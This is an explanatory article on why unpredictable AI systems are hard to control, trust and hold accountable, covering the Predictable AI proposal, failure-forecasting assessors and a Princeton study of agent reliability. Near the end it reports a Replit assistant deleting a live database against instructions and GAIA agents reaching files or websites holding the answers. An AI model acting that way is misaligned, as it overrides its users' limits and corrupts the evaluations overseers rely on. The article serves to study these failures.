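# Unpredictable AI systems: control, trust and accountability for unforeseen harms

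## The argument that unpredictable AI is hard to control, trust and hold to account

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is unpredictable to people who cannot work out beforehand what it will do. Most machines are largely predictable to their makers. An engineer who has a washing machine's program can list what the machine does at every stage, and if it does something else, a part has broken or the program is faulty. Developers of modern AI mostly train a system on examples, or reward it for good results, rather than writing out its behaviour, and then test it to find out what it does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are made this way, as are AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions, such as sending email or running code, with little human direction.

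The argument that philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have built on this has four steps:

1. The people who build, run or use an AI system cannot anticipate how it will behave.
2. So their commands and limits may not have the effect they intend.
3. So relying on the system is a gamble.
4. So when it causes harm, perhaps no one could have foreseen the harm, and no one can fairly answer for it.

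The later steps do not all depend on one another. Step 3 depends only on step 1, because relying on an unpredictable machine can be a gamble even if it has a working off switch. Step 4 depends on step 2 as well, because people ordinarily blame someone only for what that person could both foresee and change. Step 1 is also imprecise, since it does not specify who is trying to predict the behaviour or which part of it they cannot predict.

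### Where the argument came from

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign blame for ordinary machines. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. An operating manual, written or merely understood, gives users control because it lets them foresee what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which there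 are harms for which no person can fairly be blamed.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a stronger claim about step 1 in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argued that no one can precisely and consistently predict the particular actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even knowing its final goals. His proof supposes that a person could predict every decision of such a system. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the starting assumption.

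One objection is that a person of any intelligence may learn exactly what a program will do by running a second copy from the same starting point. Yampolskiy might call this observation rather than prediction, since he cites results in computer science on programs whose behaviour no one can learn except by running them. The difference matters little to an operator who can run the copy in a sealed test. The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Yampolskiy allows that people can use statistics to predict better than chance, and that they can often foresee where a system will end up without foreseeing the steps. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) applies the same definition and proof to control, the subject of step 2.

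In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere took up a question Yampolskiy had left open. They wanted to predict whether an answer will be correct or a journey safe, and they treated this as a precondition for trust, liability, control and safety. They held that predicting everything a system does is impractical and often undesirable, since people use AI partly to get things they could not have produced themselves. They also proposed a formal measure of unpredictability, which is always relative to a predictor with limited data and computing power.

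Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a legal version of this argument in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They point out that regulators assign duties on the assumption that a firm can predict the risks of its business and guard against them. But a user only sets an AI agent's goal, and the agent may pursue it in ways the user never expected. Knowledge of the risks is also split between the developer, who knows a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the firm using the model, which may not know about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that duties that depend on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable, though they don't say that nobody can be responsible.

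### Four things one might predict

Matthias's elevator example can illustrate four things that people might predict about a system: its exact action, the outcome, the kind of failure and the rate of failure. A passenger who presses the button in a tower with sixteen elevators cannot say exactly what the system will do, including which elevator will come or where the idle ones are standing. The same passenger can be almost sure of the outcome, which is getting to the right floor. The building's manager may know what kind of failure to expect, for example that the elevators leave people waiting during a conference but never open their doors on an empty shaft. The manufacturer may have records of the rate of failure without knowing who will be stuck next Tuesday.

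The same holds for a company that knows its chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong but cannot tell which one. That error rate may be enough for an insurer setting a premium. An engineer setting limits for the system needs to know the kinds of failure, or the limits will guard against the wrong thing. A supervisor deciding whether to step in needs a prediction for that particular case.

Matthias denied that the success rate settles who is responsible. He wrote in a footnote that 97% of elevators running close to their best doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question. This seems too quick, because a manufacturer who knows that a few elevators in a hundred will fall short has foreseen that some customers will suffer, though not which ones, and has chosen to sell the elevators anyway.

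Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information and effort, can anticipate a given feature of a system's behaviour. It comes in degrees. Nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, according to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

### Reliability and explanation

A system can be predictable without being reliable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions for the terms that an international panel of experts used when asked about trust in autonomous systems. It distinguishes predictability from reliability, the extent to which a system avoids failing, because a system can fail predictably. For example, a car that never starts in a frost is unreliable, but its owner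 can predict when it will fail and plan for it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference cannot hold regardless of how often the predictable system fails. Many drivers would rather have one surprise breakdown in ten years than a car that predictably won't run all winter. The preference is more persuasive where a single unexpected failure can kill someone. Terminology is also unsettled, and Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as the umbrella term, with predictability as one part of it.

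Explainability also differs from predictability, because an explanation usually comes after the event. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* focuses on whether someone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation afterwards does not settle. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents for legal reasons with one that cannot permit any accidents and so needs enough insight to predict them. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, lists both demands, that a system should do what people expect and that it should do so for reasons they can understand.

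A true explanation of one failure can help people predict the next, but it is hard to get one from a language model. A model asked for its reasoning will produce a plausible account, which Reed and colleagues warn may have no connection to how the system reached its result.

### Why current systems are hard to predict

At least six things make present AI hard to anticipate:

- Random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then usually draws one at random, so the same request can bring different answers.
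- Sensitivity to wording. A typing error or a change of layout that leaves the meaning of a request alone can still change the answer.
- Learned behaviour. No one can read off from the connection strengths in a neural network what it has learned, as Matthias noted. People have to infer it from tests, which cover only what the testers thought to try.
- Changed surroundings. The data a system meets in use may differ from the data in its training, a difference that Doyle and colleagues list as "dataset shift". Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because a database returns its columns in another order.
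- Interaction. What an agent brings about often depends on other models, tools, people and agents, and *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out that a bad result may not go back to any single decision.
- Ability beyond the observer's. A system may find a method that its observer would never have considered. This does not require general superiority, since even a limited program can surprise people by searching where they seldom look.

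A model can answer the same request differently even with random sampling turned off. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical requests to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with the randomness setting at zero. At a setting of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab for the variation at zero. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

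In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard test questions without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors and extra spaces. Average scores fell by up to about 21%. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by about 6.5% and GPT-5's by about 9.3%, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may make it look worse than it is. Both models now have successors. Older models could be far more erratic. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

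Wording and chance are separate causes of variation in a model's output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a test in which models chose twenty genes from the same data. Two similar requests could each produce very stable lists on repeated runs, yet for some models the two lists had little in common. A tester who ran only one of the requests, even a hundred times, would have overestimated how predictable those models were.

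Blame for an unforeseen harm depends partly on why the system was unpredictable. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how users see AI systems, separates "aleatory" unpredictability, which comes from real chance, from the "epistemic" kind, which comes from what the observer does not know. Even a diligent developer cannot predict the result of a fair random draw, although repeated trials reveal the odds. Epistemic unpredictability can be someone's fault, because somebody could have run more tests, or may have already run them and told no one.

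### Control, trust and accountability

Control is the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour soon enough to make a difference. People can exercise it by approving each action before it happens (a human "in the loop") or by watching and interrupting (a human "on the loop"), a distinction that Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* draws from US defence policy. Step 2 is weaker than it first appears here, because a person can use a stop button without knowing what the machine was about to do. But someone must notice the trouble soon enough, and the essay expresses doubt that people will keep up once fast AI systems are nested inside one another.

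Trust is willingness to depend on a system without checking each action, and it is well placed when it matches how the system performs. The same essay grounds trust in predictability but adds a moral part: people expect others to do what they should as well as what they usually do. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who works in telecommunications, wanted a system to deliver what is expected, "nothing more, nothing less". Another, in business software, said "I don't trust AI at all" and relied on human checks and quality gates around the model. He accepts step 3 but doesn't see it as a reason to avoid AI, since a gamble does little harm when someone inspects the result before it is used.

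Accountability means having to explain a harm and bear its consequences. An AI system cannot be accountable in this sense. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that institutions cannot make an AI system bear the consequences of its actions as they can a human agent, however well it forecasts them. Several writers reviewed in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) see control as the main purpose of accountability, because people take more care over a result when they expect to answer for it. If step 4 is right, the lack of accountability worsens the control problem in step 2, because people have less reason to control a system when no one has to answer for it.

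Liability is a narrower, legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right. Some laws impose it without proof of carelessness. Where carelessness does matter, courts consider foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated. A company can therefore be liable for a harm that none of its staff foresaw, if a careful company would have foreseen it. Readers can infer little about liability from a news report that calls a harm "unforeseen".

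Whether the argument holds for a particular system depends on what could not be predicted (the action, the outcome, the kind of failure or its rate), who could have known more and with how much effort, what control remained once the system was running, and who was held accountable for the result.

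## The Predictable AI proposal: preferring systems whose failures can be forecast

An operator may be able to predict when an AI system's results will be bad without being able to predict what the system will do. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues base a research programme on this distinction in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that present systems are largely unpredictable to people and want developers and buyers to put predictable results ahead of performance.

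Under the Predictable AI proposal, people should be able to forecast a system's validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes of using it. Examples include a correct answer, a safe journey, or the number of working hours that a coding assistant saves a firm over six months. Someone who orders an AI-written marketing speech may want surprising lines, but also wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offensive content.

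A system's errors can be hard to predict even when its behaviour is simple. If a filter labels every email as safe, anyone can predict its output, but predicting its errors requires recognising the dangerous emails, which is the job the filter was supposed to do.

### The five reasons

Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on predictability. They give each claim a few sentences and support some better than others.

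The best argument for preferring predictable systems is safety. An operator who wants to run a system only when the chance of harm is below some limit needs an estimate of that chance before each job. Without that estimate, the operator has no basis for refusing one job and accepting another.

The Predictable AI proposal links predictability to trust partly by definition, quoting a European expert group that counts predictability among the beliefs that make up trust in AI. It also points out that people can rely on a system too much or too little, and that an average score doesn't help them find the right level. For example, students who know which kinds of homework question a chatbot gets wrong can use it for the rest.

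The Predictable AI proposal mostly asserts the link between predictability and control. It quotes other researchers who call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control, and it cites work warning that a human supervisor may give a false sense of security. "Prerequisite" is too strong a word for every form of control, because a supervisor can press a stop button without a forecast, although they need some forecast to reject a decision before it takes effect.

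Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Under the Predictable AI proposal, a system can serve someone's desires, interests or values, and not just their literal instruction, only if somebody anticipates how the request will turn out for that person. That is plausible, but it makes forecasting necessary for alignment, not sufficient, because a system could predictably pursue the wrong goal.

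Under the Predictable AI proposal, liability depends on whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, not on whether the designers predicted it. As a description of the law, this claim is unsupported and ignores strict liability, which does not require carelessness. The test is more interesting as a proposed standard, and a demanding one, because a "conceivable" method may go beyond what a reasonable company would have used.

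### Measuring unpredictability

The formal part of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* starts from expected validity, the average result over the tasks a system will face. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, expected validity is the success rate, which ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) estimate. The paper illustrates the limits of this measure with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have an expected validity of 62.5%, but their failures are distributed differently according to how winding and how foggy the road is.

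The next component is a predictor, which gives a probability of success for each task before the result is known. A scoring rule then penalises the predictor for being wrong. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets its lowest average penalty by giving the true probability.

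Unpredictability, written Q, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor of a given type can reach on a given budget. For a single task i, system s and user u, with actual result v, the formula is:

Q = min over p̂ in F(b) of E[ S( p̂(i, s, u), v ) ]

F(b) is the set of predictors of type F that someone could build with budget b, which may limit data, computing power, memory or time. S is the scoring rule, and E is the average over the tasks the system will be given. Q is the smallest average penalty achieved by any predictor p̂ in the set. A longer version of the formula adds the history of past results and a time horizon, so it also covers forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet.

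Because Q depends on F and b, a system has no single level of unpredictability. One of the six cars fails mainly on winding roads, and a simple curve based on windingness predicts its failures well. Another car's failures depend on winding and fog together, so they look erratic to an observer who records only windingness, but much less so to one who also records fog. In a liability dispute, choosing F and b would amount to deciding how hard the company should have tried to predict failures.

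Some loss can remain however large the budget is. If an event happens at random 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its average Brier score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. But a measured loss of 0.21 doesn't prove that the event is random, since the observer may have missed the feature that explains it.

### Two cars with the same success rate

In a small version of the driving example, two cars each complete 10 of 16 routes, or 62.5%. The patterned car fails only on the six most winding routes. The random car has the same 37.5% chance of failing on every route.

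For the patterned car, a predictor only needs to forecast failure above a certain windingness. Its loss is 0, or very near 0 if the predictor is a smooth curve rather than a sharp cut-off. For the random car, the best forecast is a 0.625 chance of success every time. The loss is then about 0.141 on each success and 0.391 on each failure, for an average of 0.234.

A list of the six routes on which the random car failed would fit its past record perfectly. But the list's average loss on the next sixteen trips would be about 0.469, twice that of the constant forecast. This is why a predictor has to be tested on cases that were not used to build it.

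Now suppose the operator refuses every trip with a forecast chance of success below 90%. The patterned car skips the six winding routes and completes all the others. The random car makes no trips, because its forecast is always 62.5%. If the operator lowers the limit to 60%, the random car takes every trip and fails on six of them on average. Refusing six trips at random doesn't help, because each of the remaining ten still has only a 62.5% chance of success.

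The validity envelope is the largest set of conditions in which predicted validity averages at least ω and prediction loss averages at most σ. The operator chooses ω and σ. With ω at 95% and σ at 0.01, the patterned car's envelope contains the ten less winding routes, while the random car's envelope is empty.

Because this definition averages over cases, a qualifying set can include a route on which everyone knows the car will fail. If ω drops to 90%, the largest set that qualifies for the patterned car has eleven routes, with ten successes and one known failure, because ten out of eleven is 90.9%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes a threshold that applies to each case's own forecast, which would exclude the failing route. An operator concerned with safety should prefer that threshold.

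A refusal rule has worked on a real system, though an old one. In earlier work, Zhou and others built a small predictor of whether four versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would succeed at reformatting messy data. They refused any request with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2% across all requests to 69.2% among those accepted. These figures imply that the rule refused about a fifth of all requests. Nearly a third of the answers to accepted requests were still wrong, so the rule saved money but would not have made the system safe to use without checking its answers.

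### Who can make the forecast

People are not very good at forecasting when an AI system will fail. Language models tend to fail more on questions that people consider difficult, according to research that Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe, but people make poor use of this pattern when deciding which answers to reject. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people barely beat random guessing when predicting where GPT-4 would succeed.

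A system can also estimate its own chance of success. The GPT-3 models did this slightly better than the separate predictor. The largest had a Brier score of 0.096, against the predictor's 0.125. But the operator has to run the system to get its estimate, which wastes money on requests that were bound to fail. Later training on human preferences has also damaged calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. And a developer who rewards a system for accurately predicting its own success may get worse performance, because the two goals can conflict.

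More recent agents can be poor judges of their own work too. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), AI agents designed computer hardware and predicted its performance before a simulator measured it. They usually overestimated it. In one set of tasks, the prediction models the agents wrote were off by orders of magnitude on a major source of overhead. Self-estimates are still convenient, so Rabanser and colleagues base their measure of an agent's predictability on its stated confidence.

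The remaining option is a separate model, often called an assessor, trained on a system's past test results. Some assessors work before the system runs. Others, such as content filters, check the output afterwards, which is easier but comes too late if producing the output was itself costly or dangerous. An assessor can use information that is not available to the system, including other systems' results on the same task.

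Facts about the task may improve forecasts only modestly. In a competition where AI agents navigated a virtual arena to collect rewards, forecasting every result from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate cut this to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position cut it only a little further, to 0.154.

### Predictors on unfamiliar tasks

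Pacchiardi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original proposal, built PredictaBoard to evaluate models and assessors together. They paired 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which saw only the text of each question. They scored each pair by the share of questions the assessor could accept while keeping the model's error rate below a limit, such as 5%.

Most of the assessors were almost useless. They were measured by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1, and only a few assessors came near 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor could accept many questions at an error limit of 20%, but the strongest model was already right 75% of the time without an assessor. The accepted share fell sharply at a 10% limit and was almost nothing at limits stricter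 than 5%. On questions unlike those used for training, the pairs did worse, and different pairs performed best.

These assessors had to find their own patterns in the wording of questions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a method called ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or more". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with a five-person panel's.

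The same scales also describe the AI systems. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model scored between 4.2 and 4.5 on quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% on a school mathematics benchmark, which typically demands levels of 2 or below on those scales, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that demand levels of 4 to 5. Both benchmarks supposedly measure mathematical reasoning, but an average score on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

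The researchers trained one assessor for each of 15 language models to forecast individual answers, using the demand ratings as input. They compared these assessors with two that used the question's text. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
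| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings make little difference on familiar material, where the language model does just as well. They have an advantage when the material changes, especially over the cruder text method, which then does slightly worse than guessing. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes this as accurate prediction of success or failure on a specific new task. That description is generous for new benchmarks, where an AUROC of 0.75 means the assessor ranks a failure above a success about one time in four.

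The forecasts were more accurate for overall success rates than for individual tasks. Even on new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by only about 4 percentage points on average. That accuracy is more useful to an insurer covering many jobs than to a supervisor deciding whether to approve one.

The averages also obscure a difference between kinds of model, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show in the preprint of the same title. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar material to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early model that works through a problem in steps before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and other reasoning models did similarly badly. The researchers blame the 20 benchmarks, which they say overlap too little in what they demand and contain too few questions hard enough to make the strong models fail. They expect wider and harder tests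 to close most of the gap, but this was a hypothesis when they wrote. Whether they are right matters a good deal because the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models far stronger than o1.

### Forecasting the success of agents

An agent that writes software or browses the web takes many steps, so it can fail at more points. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses features of a task, the language model a coding agent runs on, and the surrounding software that lets the model act to predict whether the agent will complete the task. It makes these predictions even for tasks and combinations of model and software that are new to the predictor.

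Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, widened the test to 497 agents and 17 benchmarks. They also found a weakness in AUROC. A predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because good agents succeed more often than bad ones. A predictor that gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806, though it could not rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

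The forecasts were less accurate at ranking tasks by difficulty within a benchmark. Their correlation with actual difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included the same benchmarks and 0.225 when it did not, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the method needs little computation, an estimated one twenty-fifth of the text processing required to run ten trials of each task.

Their criticism also applies in part to the ADeLe figures. Each ADeLe assessor covers a single model, so its score cannot be inflated by differences between models, but it might be by differences between easy and hard benchmarks, at least on familiar material.

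Even a good forecast of difficulty may not help a supervisor once an agent is running. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 on a well-known set of coding tasks for a predictor that uses only fixed properties of the task. Systems that monitor the agent as it works score in the same range, so some of them may mostly be detecting hard tasks. That helps a manager decide whether to assign a task, but deciding whether to interrupt an agent requires telling a run that is going wrong from another run of the same task that will succeed.

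### How much performance to give up

A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because the forecast "it will fail" is always right. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise this problem and argue that developers should look for the best balance between validity and predictability, for example by measuring how accuracy improves as an operator refuses more cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues take the same approach in PredictaBoard, where a model that never succeeds has no acceptable questions and so cannot win.

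This answers the objection but weakens the slogan, because if the aim is a balance, predictability does not simply come before performance. The right balance depends on how bad failures and refusals are. Suppose the random car improves and now completes 14 of 16 routes on average, still with no pattern to its failures. It never refuses a trip but fails on two, while the patterned car refuses six and completes the rest. The patterned car is then the better choice only if a failure is more than three times as bad as a refusal. A crash easily is, but if a failure means a twenty-minute delay, most passengers would take the random car. A refusal may also cause harm itself, for example to someone who lives at the end of a winding road and needs to get to a hospital.

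The formula works less well for rare, severe harms. Suppose a car injures someone on one trip in 10,000, with no visible pattern. A predictor that always forecasts a safe trip has an average Brier score of 0.0001, which is only 0.0001 worse than the score of a perfect predictor. By this measure the car is almost perfectly predictable, even though nobody can tell in advance which trips will injure someone.

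The framework allows partial repairs. An operator can choose an indicator that weights an injury far more heavily than a late arrival, or can set ω at 99.99%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also suggests using a predictor to search for the worst journeys. But a predictor that learns from test results needs examples of failure, and 10,000 test drives would supply about one. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that very low error limits are crucial where a system could cause a catastrophe, but their assessors could accept almost nothing at those limits.

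Any predictor that learns from the past can fail when conditions change. Q is an average over a particular mix of tasks, so it guarantees nothing about a different mix. Suppose the patterned car's assessor learned from drives that included bends but took place only in clear weather. If the operator then moves the car to a foggy coast, the assessor will still approve every straight road with near-certainty. The passengers may be worse off than with no forecast, because the approval gives them a reason to stop watching. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that assessors can encourage such over-reliance. They judge that the benefits outweigh it, but offer no measurement to support that.

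The best available reply is the ADeLe result, in which forecasts based on ratings of a task's demands held up better on new material than forecasts based on its text, but the drop for reasoning models shows that this reply is incomplete. An operator could also keep comparing forecasts with results and withdraw the system when they diverge. This works for frequent, minor failures but helps little when the first sign of divergence is a serious accident.

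Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list responsibility for failed predictions among the unresolved ethical issues and do not propose an answer. Forecasts would still change what an operator could plausibly claim after a failure. A company could hardly call a failure unforeseen if it had sent a car down a road with a 40% predicted chance of arrival. It would have a much better case if a well-tested forecast had put the chance at 99.9%.

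## An experiment on whether newer AI agents are more predictable

A forecast that an agent will complete a task is less useful if the agent completes it on one attempt and fails on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how often this happens. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to see whether agents had become more dependable as their scores rose.

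Many people outside the field worry about this too. Rabanser and colleagues cite *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a global survey by Huang and others at Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. That category is broader than unpredictability. It includes invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them, so it would cover a chatbot that always got the same dates wrong.

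### How the team tested the agents

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys.

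Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling turned off where the software allowed it. The team also tried five rewordings of each request, made tools fail or return errors, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount.

| Dimension | Meaning in the study | Measurement |
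|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task brings the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change | Accuracy under faults, new formats or rewording, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent can tell when it is likely to fail | Stated confidence compared with results |
| Safety | Failures do limited harm | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly |

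"Predictability" here covers only an agent's forecasts of its own success. Consistency and robustness matter just as much to an outside observer, who must predict the next run from past results. The team's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

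### The consistency score

The main measure of consistency looks only at whether the agent succeeded. If p̂ is the share of runs in which it completed a given task, the score for that task is:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs on a task, its score for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give a score of 0.04, and five give a score of 1. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

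Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A developer demonstrating what the agent can do might quote the first figure, but a company that needs five refunds handled correctly should look at the second.

An agent that always fails the same two tasks out of ten, like the car that failed only on winding roads, has the same 80% success rate but scores 1 for consistency. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the consistency score means little without the success rate.

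Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every run would score 0.36 over very many runs, but its average score from batches of five is about 0.49, because in some batches all five runs happen to have the same outcome. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 in batches of five, rather than the 0 it would score over very many runs.

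The team's first version of the formula had the opposite fault, according to its online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. That version gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same result, so four successes out of five scored as badly as a near-even split. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the published paper uses the corrected formula.

### What changed in two years

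Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team suggests that τ-bench's airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-ended work on the web.

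The rise in the overall score looks small partly because of how the team built the score. Robustness makes up a third of it and had little room to rise, since it ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 across the 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard. The separate measures show more clearly what changed.

Recent agents, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they succeeded overall, although most were still far too confident on τ-bench. They improved less at telling which tasks they had completed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which tasks to check. On τ-bench, recent models generally got better at separating their successes from their failures, but for most of them, accepting only the most confident results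 would have worked no better than choosing results at random. On GAIA, this ability did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80% of its tasks, but its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The dashboard subtracts the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, and on that scale the agent got 0.81. A constant forecast of 80% would have got 0.84, since its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents did better than a constant forecast of their own success rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because nobody knows the success rate before the test. But an operator who keeps records would soon know it roughly, and could then ignore the confidence that most of these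 agents report.

How developers test and train models may be part of the cause. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards a model for guessing when it should express doubt. They add that the damage can grow in an agent, because one overconfident decision shapes later steps.

Consistency remained low across all models. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in a different order between runs, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. Weak agents can also be consistent by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, with a success rate of 16.7%, had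 a higher outcome-consistency score than 10 of the other 14.

Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a new format. They differed more in how they handled rewording, and several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when the team paraphrased the request. This is odd, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than a change of wording. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA request may run a completely different web search, whereas the airline's system allows only a few sensible actions.

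The newest models also broke fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results matter more when nobody checks the agent's work. The team gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reads its suggestions, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review. The team recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial into real use.

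The team also argues that its tests could have given early warning of several well-known failures. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being instructed not to. Testing the agent with reworded versions of that instruction might have shown that it did not reliably obey it. This is plausible, but the team made the argument after the failure and did not test Replit's agent.

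### Limits of the experiment

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one set of surrounding software. Another AI model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Turning off random sampling may have made agents look more reliable than they are in use, since developers often need some randomness to get the best accuracy.

An audit of the GAIA tests also found that some agents had access to a file containing the correct answers, and that others went straight to websites that hosted copies of them. The team blocked access to the file and the websites before producing the final results.

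In late November 2026, Princeton's dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding of slow progress does not cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the later Claude models.

### Newer models on simple questions

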